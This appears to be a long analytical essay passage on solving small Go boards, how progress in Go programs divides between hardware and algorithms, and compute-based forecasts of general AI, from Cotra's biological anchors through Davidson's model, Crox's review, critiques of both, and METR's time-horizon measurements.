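Solving a board removes that gap, but only for very small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes the best results as of October 2026. Their solver, Sanko, uses the rule that no move may recreate an earlier position. This rule makes solving harder because a move's legality depends on the whole game so far, so a result for one position may be wrong when the same position arises by another route.

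Sanko reuses a stored proof unless the winner would have to repeat an earlier position. If only the loser would repeat a position, the proof still holds because the loser has one fewer option. On a 3×7 board, this reduced the work from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

On 5×5, Black wins all 25 points. The previous solver for these rules took more than five hours to prove this, while Sanko takes 16 minutes on six processor threads and about a minute and a half on a machine with 192 threads. The largest boards Sanko has solved have 30 intersections. Black wins by 4 on 5×6 and by 8 on 3×10. On 4×7, an earlier solver that used a simpler ban on repetition gave Black all 28 points, but under the stricter rule Black wins by only 12.

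For boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three extra points. A 6×6 board would need around 50 days or more on the same machine, and Kharma and Schintke consider it out of reach without a qualitative advance. Single-row boards don't fit this pattern. The harder of the two proofs for 1×18 took nearly 4,000 times as many steps as 5×5, which has seven more points. Sanko can seldom reuse a proof on a single row because play there consists largely of captures and recaptures. It also had to do without some of its shortcuts on these boards.

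Other researchers are using neural networks to guide solvers. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) studies 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant in which Black starts with two stones and White wins by keeping a single group alive. The leading solver uses a network trained in AlphaZero's style to predict how long a proof will be instead of who will win, then searches where the proof looks shortest. A wrong prediction can slow the search but can't make the proof wrong. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) works on the same variant using stored results for seki, positions in which neither side can safely capture the other.

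The full board has 331 more points than the largest boards Sanko has solved. If the work kept growing tenfold for every two or three added points, solving 19×19 Go would take 10^110 to 10^165 times as much work as solving 5×6. Superhuman play has become cheap enough for a hobbyist, but solving the full game exactly is still as hopeless as the counts of positions suggested.

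## How much of the progress came from computing power

Between the 1990s and 2016, the best Go programs moved from single PCs to a cluster with over a thousand processors. Over the same years, programmers replaced hand-written rules with tree search and neural networks. To extrapolate the trend in strength, forecasters need to know how much of it came from hardware, because computing power grows fairly predictably, unlike the supply of good ideas. Two studies attribute around half of the progress to hardware, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for that figure.

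### A stone a year

Grace found in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The Ing challenges and Zen's ratings on KGS both show a similar rate, but for the years before programs played on KGS, Grace had to rely on impressions from David Fotland and the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the early figures were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

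Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting what hardware would have added from the total progress. The experiments with MoGo, FatMan and Pachi had shown gains of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power, shrinking as the number of playouts rose. She concluded that this was consistent with hardware accounting for around half of the progress.

That estimate is loose because hardware's share depends on how many rating points a rank is worth. Roughly, if computing speed doubles every eighteen months and each doubling adds 100 points, faster hardware adds 67 points a year. European ratings put amateur ranks 100 points apart, so hardware would account for 67% of a stone a year. On the scale that DeepMind used for AlphaGo, a rank is worth about 230 points, and the figure falls to 29%. The estimate of "around half" lies between the two.

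Grace found a similar balance in other fields, with gains from better algorithms 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware across the six areas she studied. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes an example from a draft of her report in which a calculation became 43 million times faster. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives hardware 39% of it. Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, so such examples may overstate the gains from algorithms.

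Gains in Go strength are harder to divide between hardware and algorithms than gains in speed, because the value of a method can depend on the hardware that runs it. Gains in speed are easy to divide if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of the work on any machine.

### A regression on 104 results

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated the effect of hardware from historical data instead of scaling experiments. They gathered results of games between programs and people and worked out each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap. They then converted the ranks to Elo using the European scale. Data on early hardware were scarce, so they used only the period since 1990, which left 104 observations. They fitted the line

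Elo = a + 246 · log₁₀ C,

where C is the computing power the program used, in operations per second, and a is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore goes with 246 more points, and a doubling with 74. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% of the variance in ratings. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the other 51% is the variance that remains around the fitted line.

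The 49% measures how closely ratings tracked computing power, which can differ from the share of progress that hardware caused. Suppose that computers double in speed every year, that each doubling adds 50 points, and that new algorithms add another 50 points a year. Ratings then rise by 100 points a year. A regression of ratings on computing power would estimate a gain of 100 points per doubling and explain 100% of the variance, although hardware supplied only half the gain. A regression on the calendar year would fit just as well.

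Computing power can also account for a low share of the variance when hardware matters a great deal. Thompson and colleagues found that chess ratings rose by 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in Go, but computing power accounted for 88% of the variance in chess. The share was lower in Go because its ratings were more scattered, typically lying about 400 points from the trend line, compared with 180 in chess.

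The share of progress attributed to computing power even depends on the scale used for the ratings. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of Elo instead of Elo itself, the share for Go rose from 49% to 63%, though the programs were the same. There is no good reason to prefer the logarithm, since the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

A different calculation from the same study attributes a much larger share of the progress to hardware. The computing power that Go programs used grew by about 95% a year. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that growth is worth 71 points a year, so hardware would account for 85% of the average annual rise of 84 points. This comparison is imperfect because the 84-point average covers the period since the 1970s. The total growth in computing power is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as a hundred billion-fold in one place and 390 million-fold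 in another. At 95% a year, 390 million-fold growth takes about 30 years, which fits a start in 1990, while a hundred billion-fold takes 38.

### Evidence that computing power was a cause

Two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. To allow for this, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis on changes from one observation to the next, to see whether larger jumps in computing power went with larger jumps in strength. In Go they did, and the slope fell only slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, though the share of variance explained halved to 24%. In chess the slope fell to 93 points and the share to 3%.

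The Go result is decent evidence that hardware made programs stronger, but it doesn't isolate hardware's effect. A team that can afford a large cluster can often afford good researchers too. DeepMind brought both to Go at once, but comparing AlphaGo with the program before it attributes the whole jump to the change in computing power. The analysis also provides almost no measurement of how much everything else contributed. It estimates that gains unrelated to hardware averaged 1.5 points per step, with a standard error of 35. Over 103 steps, one standard error adds up to about 3,600 points, more than the rating difference between GNU Go and the largest version of AlphaGo.

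Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more computing improves results, and that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars based on those results. In Go, hardware costs peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers used a supercomputer, and again with AlphaGo. This is a good argument that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from it, because the experiments keep the software fixed, while the software used over that history changed.

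Their conclusion also covers more than hardware. They credit half or more of the improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". AlphaGo's networks needed GPUs to run at a useful speed, so under this wording they could count as part of computing power's contribution. In that case, the 49% does not separate the effect of hardware from the effect of ideas.

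### Trading software for hardware

*How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 2015) describes a graph that is more useful than a single figure for hardware's share of the progress. The graph has hardware on one axis and software quality on the other, with a curve through all the combinations that produce the same playing strength. MoGo with 64 simulations per move and FatMan with 1,024 lie on the same curve, four doublings apart. At eighteen months per doubling, that is six years of hardware progress, although both programs were available in 2008. Grace noted that each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing, so the real difference in hardware was probably smaller.

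Grace used this picture to question forecasts that date human-level AI to the arrival of hardware equal to the brain. Such forecasts assume one required level of hardware and one of software, whereas a frontier allows many combinations. The usefulness of a hardware trend depends on the frontier's shape. If even a large improvement in software replaces only a little hardware, good and bad programs will reach a given strength at about the same time, and the trend gives a reasonable date. If better software can replace a lot of hardware, the date depends mainly on the programmers. Grace had no strong evidence for either shape in general, and had seen data only for parts of the frontier in chess and Go.

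In chess, better software has greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of play. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that the modern program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on a 1994 PC, with about 100 times less computing power than older programs needed. But chess programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow machines than conventional ones did, so which method is better can depend on the speed of the computer.

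AlphaGo's designers also had to trade accuracy for speed. The most accurate version of the policy network won 69% of games against the standard version when neither used search, but it was too slow for AlphaGo's timed search. With fast enough hardware, it would presumably have improved the full program too.

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines can separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms better than a regression can. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* does this with Stockfish and, based on fast games, attributes about half of its gain over eight years to algorithms. For Go, published ratings cover three of the four combinations of program and machine. The estimate for the fourth, Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's CPUs, assumes a gain of 60 rating points per doubling of computing power, which is what MoGo gained at its highest setting.

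| Program | One machine | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | About 2,280 (estimated) |
| AlphaGo | 2,181, with one GPU | 3,168 |

Going from Crazy Stone without the cluster to AlphaGo with it adds 1,239 points. If Crazy Stone gets the cluster first and AlphaGo then replaces it, hardware adds about 350 points and software about 890, so hardware's share is 28%. If AlphaGo replaces Crazy Stone first and then gets the cluster, software adds about 250 points and hardware 990, or 80%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because more than 600 points came from having the new program and the new machines together, and no measurement can assign those points to one or the other. Averaging the two shares gives 54%, close to Grace's figure of one half, but the average is a convention for sharing credit.

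### How much hardware would have replaced AlphaGo's methods

The frontier also suggests asking how much extra hardware the older program would have needed to match AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues rated the cluster version of AlphaGo 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. At 246 points per tenfold increase, Crazy Stone would have needed

10^(1,211/246) ≈ 84,000

times as much computing power. Even rounding the gap to 1,200 lowers the answer to about 75,000, because the gap is in the exponent. At eighteen months per doubling, hardware would take about 25 years to become 84,000 times as fast, so a program of Crazy Stone's kind would have caught up around 2040.

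The answer depends heavily on what each doubling adds.

| Assumed gain | Extra computing power for 1,211 points |
|---|---|
| 100 points per doubling, the rough average in the early experiments | 4,400 times |
| 246 points per tenfold increase | 84,000 times |
| 209 points per tenfold increase | 620,000 times |
| 60 points per doubling | 1.2 million times |
| 60 points for the last measured doubling, then 30% less each time | No amount is enough |

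The last row extends the decline that MoGo showed on the full board. This extrapolation is pessimistic and rests on two measurements, but the direction is well supported. If the ratings are comparable, 84,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The 1,211-point gap and the rule may use different rating scales. The gap comes from DeepMind's scale, on which it equals 5.3 amateur ranks. On the European scale, 5.3 ranks are only about 530 points, and the same rule gives 10^(530/246), or roughly 140 times as much computing power. Hardware would take only eleven years to supply that. Thompson and colleagues probably mixed the two scales, since they give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,135, in line with DeepMind's figures. The correct conversion is therefore unclear, and the choice makes more difference than most of the rows in the table.

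These figures count only the hardware used during play. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo's main networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in total, or 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the work of generating 30 million games for the value network. AlphaGo's cluster could have done those 1,450 GPU-days of work in a little over a week. Leaving out training is a far more serious problem for AlphaGo Zero, which seems to have become stronger while using less computing power when measured in operations per second during play.

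### Sutton and Brooks

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes most progress in AI to computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computing power overtake these programs. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. In Go, he writes, efforts to use human knowledge to avoid search proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale.

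The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that machine learning still needs human ingenuity, which now goes into designing the network, the training procedure and the data. His main example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need orders of magnitude more training. Brooks wants comparisons to count all the resources a method uses, including human work and energy.

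Much of the Go record supports Sutton. Programs built on hand-written knowledge were still around 6 kyu when Zen reached 4 dan. Bourki and colleagues gave MoGo exact knowledge of capturing races, and none of the resulting versions beat the original. AlphaGo's hand-made inputs did help. A version whose policy network received only the positions of the stones and the order of recent moves won 34% of games against the full version, which made it about 115 Elo points, or half a rank, weaker. But AlphaGo Zero, which used neither those inputs nor human games, was far stronger than AlphaGo.

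Sutton leaves out how long it took to find an effective way of searching in Go. In 1993 Brügmann's PC could already play a few hundred random games a minute, enough for at least a small tree search on a 9×9 board, but Coulom added the tree only thirteen years later. More computing power would not have produced that idea. The chess-style program Suzie also used search, yet it remained hundreds of points behind MoGo.

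Better methods also changed how the computing power was used. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. Since AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions, it used roughly tens of millions of times as much computing on each one. Sutton is right that AlphaGo depended on massive computation, but researchers had to work out that evaluating each position more thoroughly was a better use of it than examining more positions.

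AlphaGo's value network is a good example of the ingenuity Brooks has in mind, because it worked only after the researchers changed how they chose its training positions. AlphaGo Zero gained its knowledge of Go from self-play, but people chose its convolutional network, search and training target.

Brooks was less right about cost. He feared that heavy computing would put AI research beyond the reach of individuals and even large university departments. This was true of AlphaGo Zero in 2017, but KataGo greatly reduced the cost two years later, and a hobbyist can now afford to train a strong program. Some of KataGo's saving came from adding Go knowledge back into the program, which suggests that such knowledge is still useful when computing power is scarce.

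The larger difficulty is that forecasters can't use Sutton's lesson to predict when a program will succeed or which method it will use. Someone who fully accepted the lesson in 2007 could have backed either Hsu's brute-force machine or the Monte Carlo programs, since both were general methods that could use any amount of computing power available.

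## The 2020 forecast of general AI from the computing power of the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to match a human brain. He compared the retina with vision programs that did similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain to get about 10^13 calculations a second. He projected from the trend in hardware that strong AI (human-level general intelligence) would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with this forecast. By 2015 AlphaGo, which could only play Go, ran on a cluster that did more than 10^13 multiplications a second for its policy network alone.

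Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a human-level mind. Producing one may take far more, just as AlphaGo Zero needed far more compute to train than to play. The best-known later forecast of this kind, usually called "biological anchors", therefore starts from training compute. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050.

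### Six estimates of the training compute

Cotra took the brain as proof that some finite amount of computing is enough for general intelligence. She turned this idea into six estimates, or anchors, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The evolution anchor counts the computing that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and got about 10^41 operations. The lifetime anchor counts only what one brain does between birth and age 32, which came to about 10^27 operations. She raised this to 10^28, partly because things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

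Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much computing per second as the brain. A network with more parameters, the adjustable weights, needs more training examples. Each example also costs more if it takes longer to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra called this period the horizon. In Go self-play, for instance, a result arrives only at the end of a game. Roughly,

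training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

Her short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes of experience, the medium horizon from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long horizon from about 12 days to about 32 years. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but its network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

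| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

These are Epoch AI's rounded medians, and a few differ from those in Cotra's text by up to a factor of ten. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

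Cotra's medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and she turned the whole range into a probability distribution. Hsu's estimates of the computation needed to judge a Go position covered an even wider range, but he based his plans on the favourable end.

### From compute to a date

Whether a developer can afford the training depends on its spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million.

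She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a fixed result every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total reduction at a factor ranging from 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. The medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily, had a halving time of two years and a cap of 1,000.

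For each year, the model calculates the probability of transformative AI by that year as the share of the distribution of requirements that the largest affordable run would cover. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A simple division gets close to the same date. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34, or 3 × 10^11 times as many, which is about 38 doublings. On Cotra's assumptions, spending supplies 0.5 doublings a year, falling prices 0.4 and algorithms 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Then

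38 / 1.4 ≈ 27 years,

which gives 2047. With her cap, algorithms supply only 10 of the 38 doublings. Spending and prices have to supply the other 28 at 0.9 a year, which takes 31 years and gives 2051. This version leaves out the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025, which would bring the date forward, and her ceiling on spending, which could push it back.

The division has the same form as the one that put a full list of Go positions 770 years away, and both dates depend on whether the numerator is what the task requires. At 1.4 doublings a year, a tenfold error in the numerator moves the date by only 2.4 years. Without any caps, the lifetime anchor gives 2032 and the evolution anchor 2063, although the two differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

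### Davidson's model and Crox's review

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. His report for Open Philanthropy defines the effective compute of the largest training run as

software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent,

so doubling any of the three has the same effect. The main addition is feedback. As AI systems take over more of the work, including research on chips and algorithms, all three quantities grow faster. Davidson's target also differs from Cotra's. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023), artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

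Nobody can score Cotra's median yet, because transformative AI has not arrived and 2050 is far off, but the inputs are easier to check. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right and was wrong mainly about one number. He draws on John Crox's February 2025 review of Davidson's model, which used newer data from Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but algorithms were becoming 3.0 times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times. He writes that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2043 and predicts it in 2030 with the newer numbers.

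Crox's own figures support the correction to algorithmic progress, but they show a second error of about the same size.

| Growth per year | Davidson's original inputs | Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | About 1.9 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 times | About 3 times |
| Effective compute | About 2.5 times | About 12 times |

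The 1.9 is the product of the growth rates that Crox lists for Davidson's model. Both inputs were too low by a factor of a little over two each year. Crox puts the growth in spending at about 2.5 times a year and in computing per dollar at 1.35 to 1.6 times. Alexander's total for effective compute is slightly lower than Crox's, at 10.7 times a year, including a factor of 3.6 from physical compute. He also gives 3.6 as the yearly improvement that Cotra and Davidson expected. This looks like a mistake, since Crox puts Davidson's at 2.5 and Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about the same.

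The date of 2030 depends partly on growth rates, but Crox also lowered the effective compute that AGI requires from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He got the new figure by guessing that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then applying Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times as much effective compute. He tested the two changes separately and together.

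| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The year 2026 has nearly passed without full automation. The lower requirement alone moved the date further than the new growth rates did, but it is also much less certain, and Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data. Alexander is right that better growth rates would have shortened the forecast considerably, but on their own they move the date in Davidson's model only to 2034.

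The simplified division shows how the errors interact in Cotra's version. The next table gives the date for the medium-horizon anchor, recalculated with Alexander's figures of 3.0 for algorithms and 3.6 for physical compute.

| Growth assumed from 2020 | No limit on algorithmic gains | Algorithmic gains capped at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2047 | 2051 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2035 | 2051 |
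| Physical compute corrected | 2036 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 2031 | 2035 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress does not change the forecast date if the cap stays in place. The gain from algorithms reaches its thousandfold cap well before 2051 at either rate, and the date then depends on spending and prices. The table exaggerates Cotra's error on spending because it applies her slower rate from 2020 instead of 2025, and other anchors had different caps. Still, Alexander's conclusion that one wrong parameter could make the whole forecast wrong holds here only if the cap was wrong too.

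### Why Cotra expected slow algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

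Cotra also knew of Grace's 2013 study of six fields, including Go, but decided not to examine it in detail. Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom, and little of it was about machine learning. Its results were also harder to convert into the quantity Cotra wanted, the fall in the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on a colleague who knew the study and thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

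Reading Grace more closely would probably not have corrected the forecast. Those halving times correspond to growth of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year, and the image-recognition result to about 1.7, all well short of 3.0. Cotra then chose slower rates than her main source showed, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a benchmark such as image recognition, but they can't yet measure progress on a transformative model because none exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

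Alexander further explains that, according to later research, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so most of the possible reductions in computation had already been made, while many remained at the frontier. In Go, for example, KataGo had already cut computation fiftyfold relative to ELF OpenGo less than two years after AlphaZero. At a rate of one halving every two years, the same reduction would have taken more than eleven years. Go is one narrow game, but the computation needed for a task can evidently fall quickly after a first, wasteful success.

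The figure of 3.0 is also uncertain. Epoch AI derived it from limited data that combined different tests, and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Crox also warns that an algorithm may not multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale. Similarly, much of the advantage of AlphaGo's methods over Crazy Stone appeared only with enough GPUs.

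### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objects to the anchors themselves. He argues that the amount of computing that brains or evolution used is a very poor guide to how much an AI will need, because an AI will use its computing differently. The comparison is informative only if both turn computing into ability at similar rates, and he sees no reason to think they do. He wrote the essay as a series of dialogues with invented versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. When the Open Philanthropy character says that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too, Yudkowsky answers that people keep trying this and "It's never worked." He predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another such estimate with AGI 30 years away. Alexander quotes this passage in his 2022 review.

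He thought AGI would probably arrive eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution and many people are working on it. But he thought it was almost impossible to predict when. People had foreseen nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He still expected AGI well before 2050, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first.

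The history of Go supports part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Nobody could have inferred from the game or from human players that AlphaGo would use its computing power so differently from Deep Blue. But Cotra's unit is better than the one the Go forecasters used. Jones could predict strength at Hex from training compute because he had measured how programs of that kind perform. Cotra had measurements of the slope of progress in existing networks, but none of the level at which a network becomes transformative. She took that level from the anchors, and Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest on this point.

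Alexander discussed the same problem in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his first review of Cotra's report. He pointed out that a program could in principle play Go by searching the whole tree. Any cleverer method then counts as a more efficient way of doing something already possible, which is algorithmic progress of the kind Cotra's model includes. But AlphaGo's saving in computation over a full search was too large for anyone to have predicted from a trend in efficiency. The comparison is not quite fair, because a full search would play perfectly. Still, Cotra's caps allowed savings of at most a factor of 100,000, which leaves little room for a new method of that kind.

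By February 2026, Alexander thought Cotra and Yudkowsky had each been partly right. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner than her date, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something better replaced it, and deep learning seemed to be succeeding quickly.

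### An upper limit instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with critics about most of the report's weaknesses but still thought it useful. He saw the method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date (Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*). Training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build a general AI. If that will be affordable by some year, a cleverer method will probably work sooner, so the year is a rough upper limit. Cotra thought her model gave too low a probability for later dates, since by then researchers would probably have found other ways to build general AI.

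Defending the forecast as an upper limit makes the claim weaker but more plausible. The limit's usefulness depends on how tight it is. The time needed to solve Go by exhaustive search is also an upper limit on when computers will play it well, but that limit was useless because such a search is physically impossible. Cotra's limit was within a human lifetime, at a time when many people gave AGI little thought, so it could change somebody's mind even if AGI arrived much earlier. But a median of 2050 is easy to mistake for a best guess, and Yudkowsky complained that people at Open Philanthropy had treated it as one.

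He returned to this in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), which asked for evidence that views like Cotra's had not controlled the foundation's funding. One commenter agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized the foundation's position in 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical research, because people tend to plan for short timelines anyway, since their work would have more influence if timelines were short. The commenter called the approach the worst way of predicting timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried", and thought its main fault was leaving out the speed-up from AI that helps with research. That omission can't be the whole explanation for the long timeline, because Davidson's model includes the speed-up and still gave a date in the early 2040s.

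This defender also identified which of the anchors' assumptions needs the most support, namely that engineered things are worse than natural ones by a roughly constant factor across different fields. The evidence for this was an eight-page document comparing a few technologies. The comparison with the brain remains a numerical analogy without better evidence, such as more comparisons, a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, and a check on whether the gap was the same in 1950 or 2000.

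### Hidden parameters

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report's elaborate structure rested on very few assumptions. Nostalgebraist thought the model was mostly a restatement of the belief that Moore's law would continue, since enough growth in computing will eventually make any computation feasible, even a rerun of evolution. The post added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had admitted to spending little time on this forecast, but nostalgebraist's complaint was that "she spent time on the wrong things."

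Alexander did not think Moore's law had mattered much in the end, but he credited nostalgebraist with noticing the weak parameter. In the simplified division, correcting the growth rates moves the date by sixteen years, whether or not the cap applies. The anchor would have to change by nearly seven orders of magnitude to move the date that far. Most of the structure of Cotra's report concerns the anchors.

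Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related criticism. Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute required, but single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. The model therefore left out some of the uncertainty that mattered most and was too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

### The 2026 reply to Alexander

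Alexander had partly defended the anchors by arguing that their extremes cancel out. He wrote that the estimate barely changes if one keeps only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. A critic on the forum LessWrong rejected this in 2026, comparing Cotra with an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one extreme and the arrival of aliens at the other. Even if the two cancel out, a prime minister would doubt the numbers in between. The critic's actual example was the evolution anchor, in which nematodes do over 90% of the computing. The critic argued that the thoughts of individual worms had no bearing on how humans evolved, so a method that counts them is not measuring what it is meant to measure.

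The critic also explained when multiplying guesses gives a useful estimate. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, because people can make each guess roughly right from ordinary experience. It fails if even one guess has no connection to reality. Cotra's horizon length could lie anywhere between one second and one billion seconds, and she named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

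This is a good argument against trusting the average because the extremes cancel out, but it doesn't explain as well why the forecast came out late. Crox's growth rates, which have nothing to do with worms, account for several years of the error on their own.

The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved models a lot by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which is similar to search in Go. The critic thought this explained much of the recent progress and was the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had considered it too small to count. A commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, and that the gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude by which training has grown. Whichever is right, Cotra's model counts only training compute,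 so it can't represent a trade between training and longer computation at answer time. Hsu, by contrast, had left out training.

### The same model with other numbers

People who agree on the structure of a compute-anchored model can still get very different dates from it. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who regarded her framework as the best available, recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the model could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, its users did not admit that they started with an intuition and chose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role.

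In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. It asked for predictions of several of Cotra's inputs, including hardware prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model, given the superforecasters' answers, produces about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters for that probability directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently did not accept the step from affordable compute to transformative AI, and more data on prices and spending could not have settled that disagreement.

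## Forecasts of general AI from measured trends

Compute-anchored forecasts require a guess about how much computing general AI needs. Some forecasters avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend, as Yamashita and Bostrom did with the ranks of Go programs. Go players already had ranks and handicaps, but researchers have had to invent scales for general AI.

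### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve of the form

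p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose that h is 2 hours and β is 0.6. The model should then complete 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of 8-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

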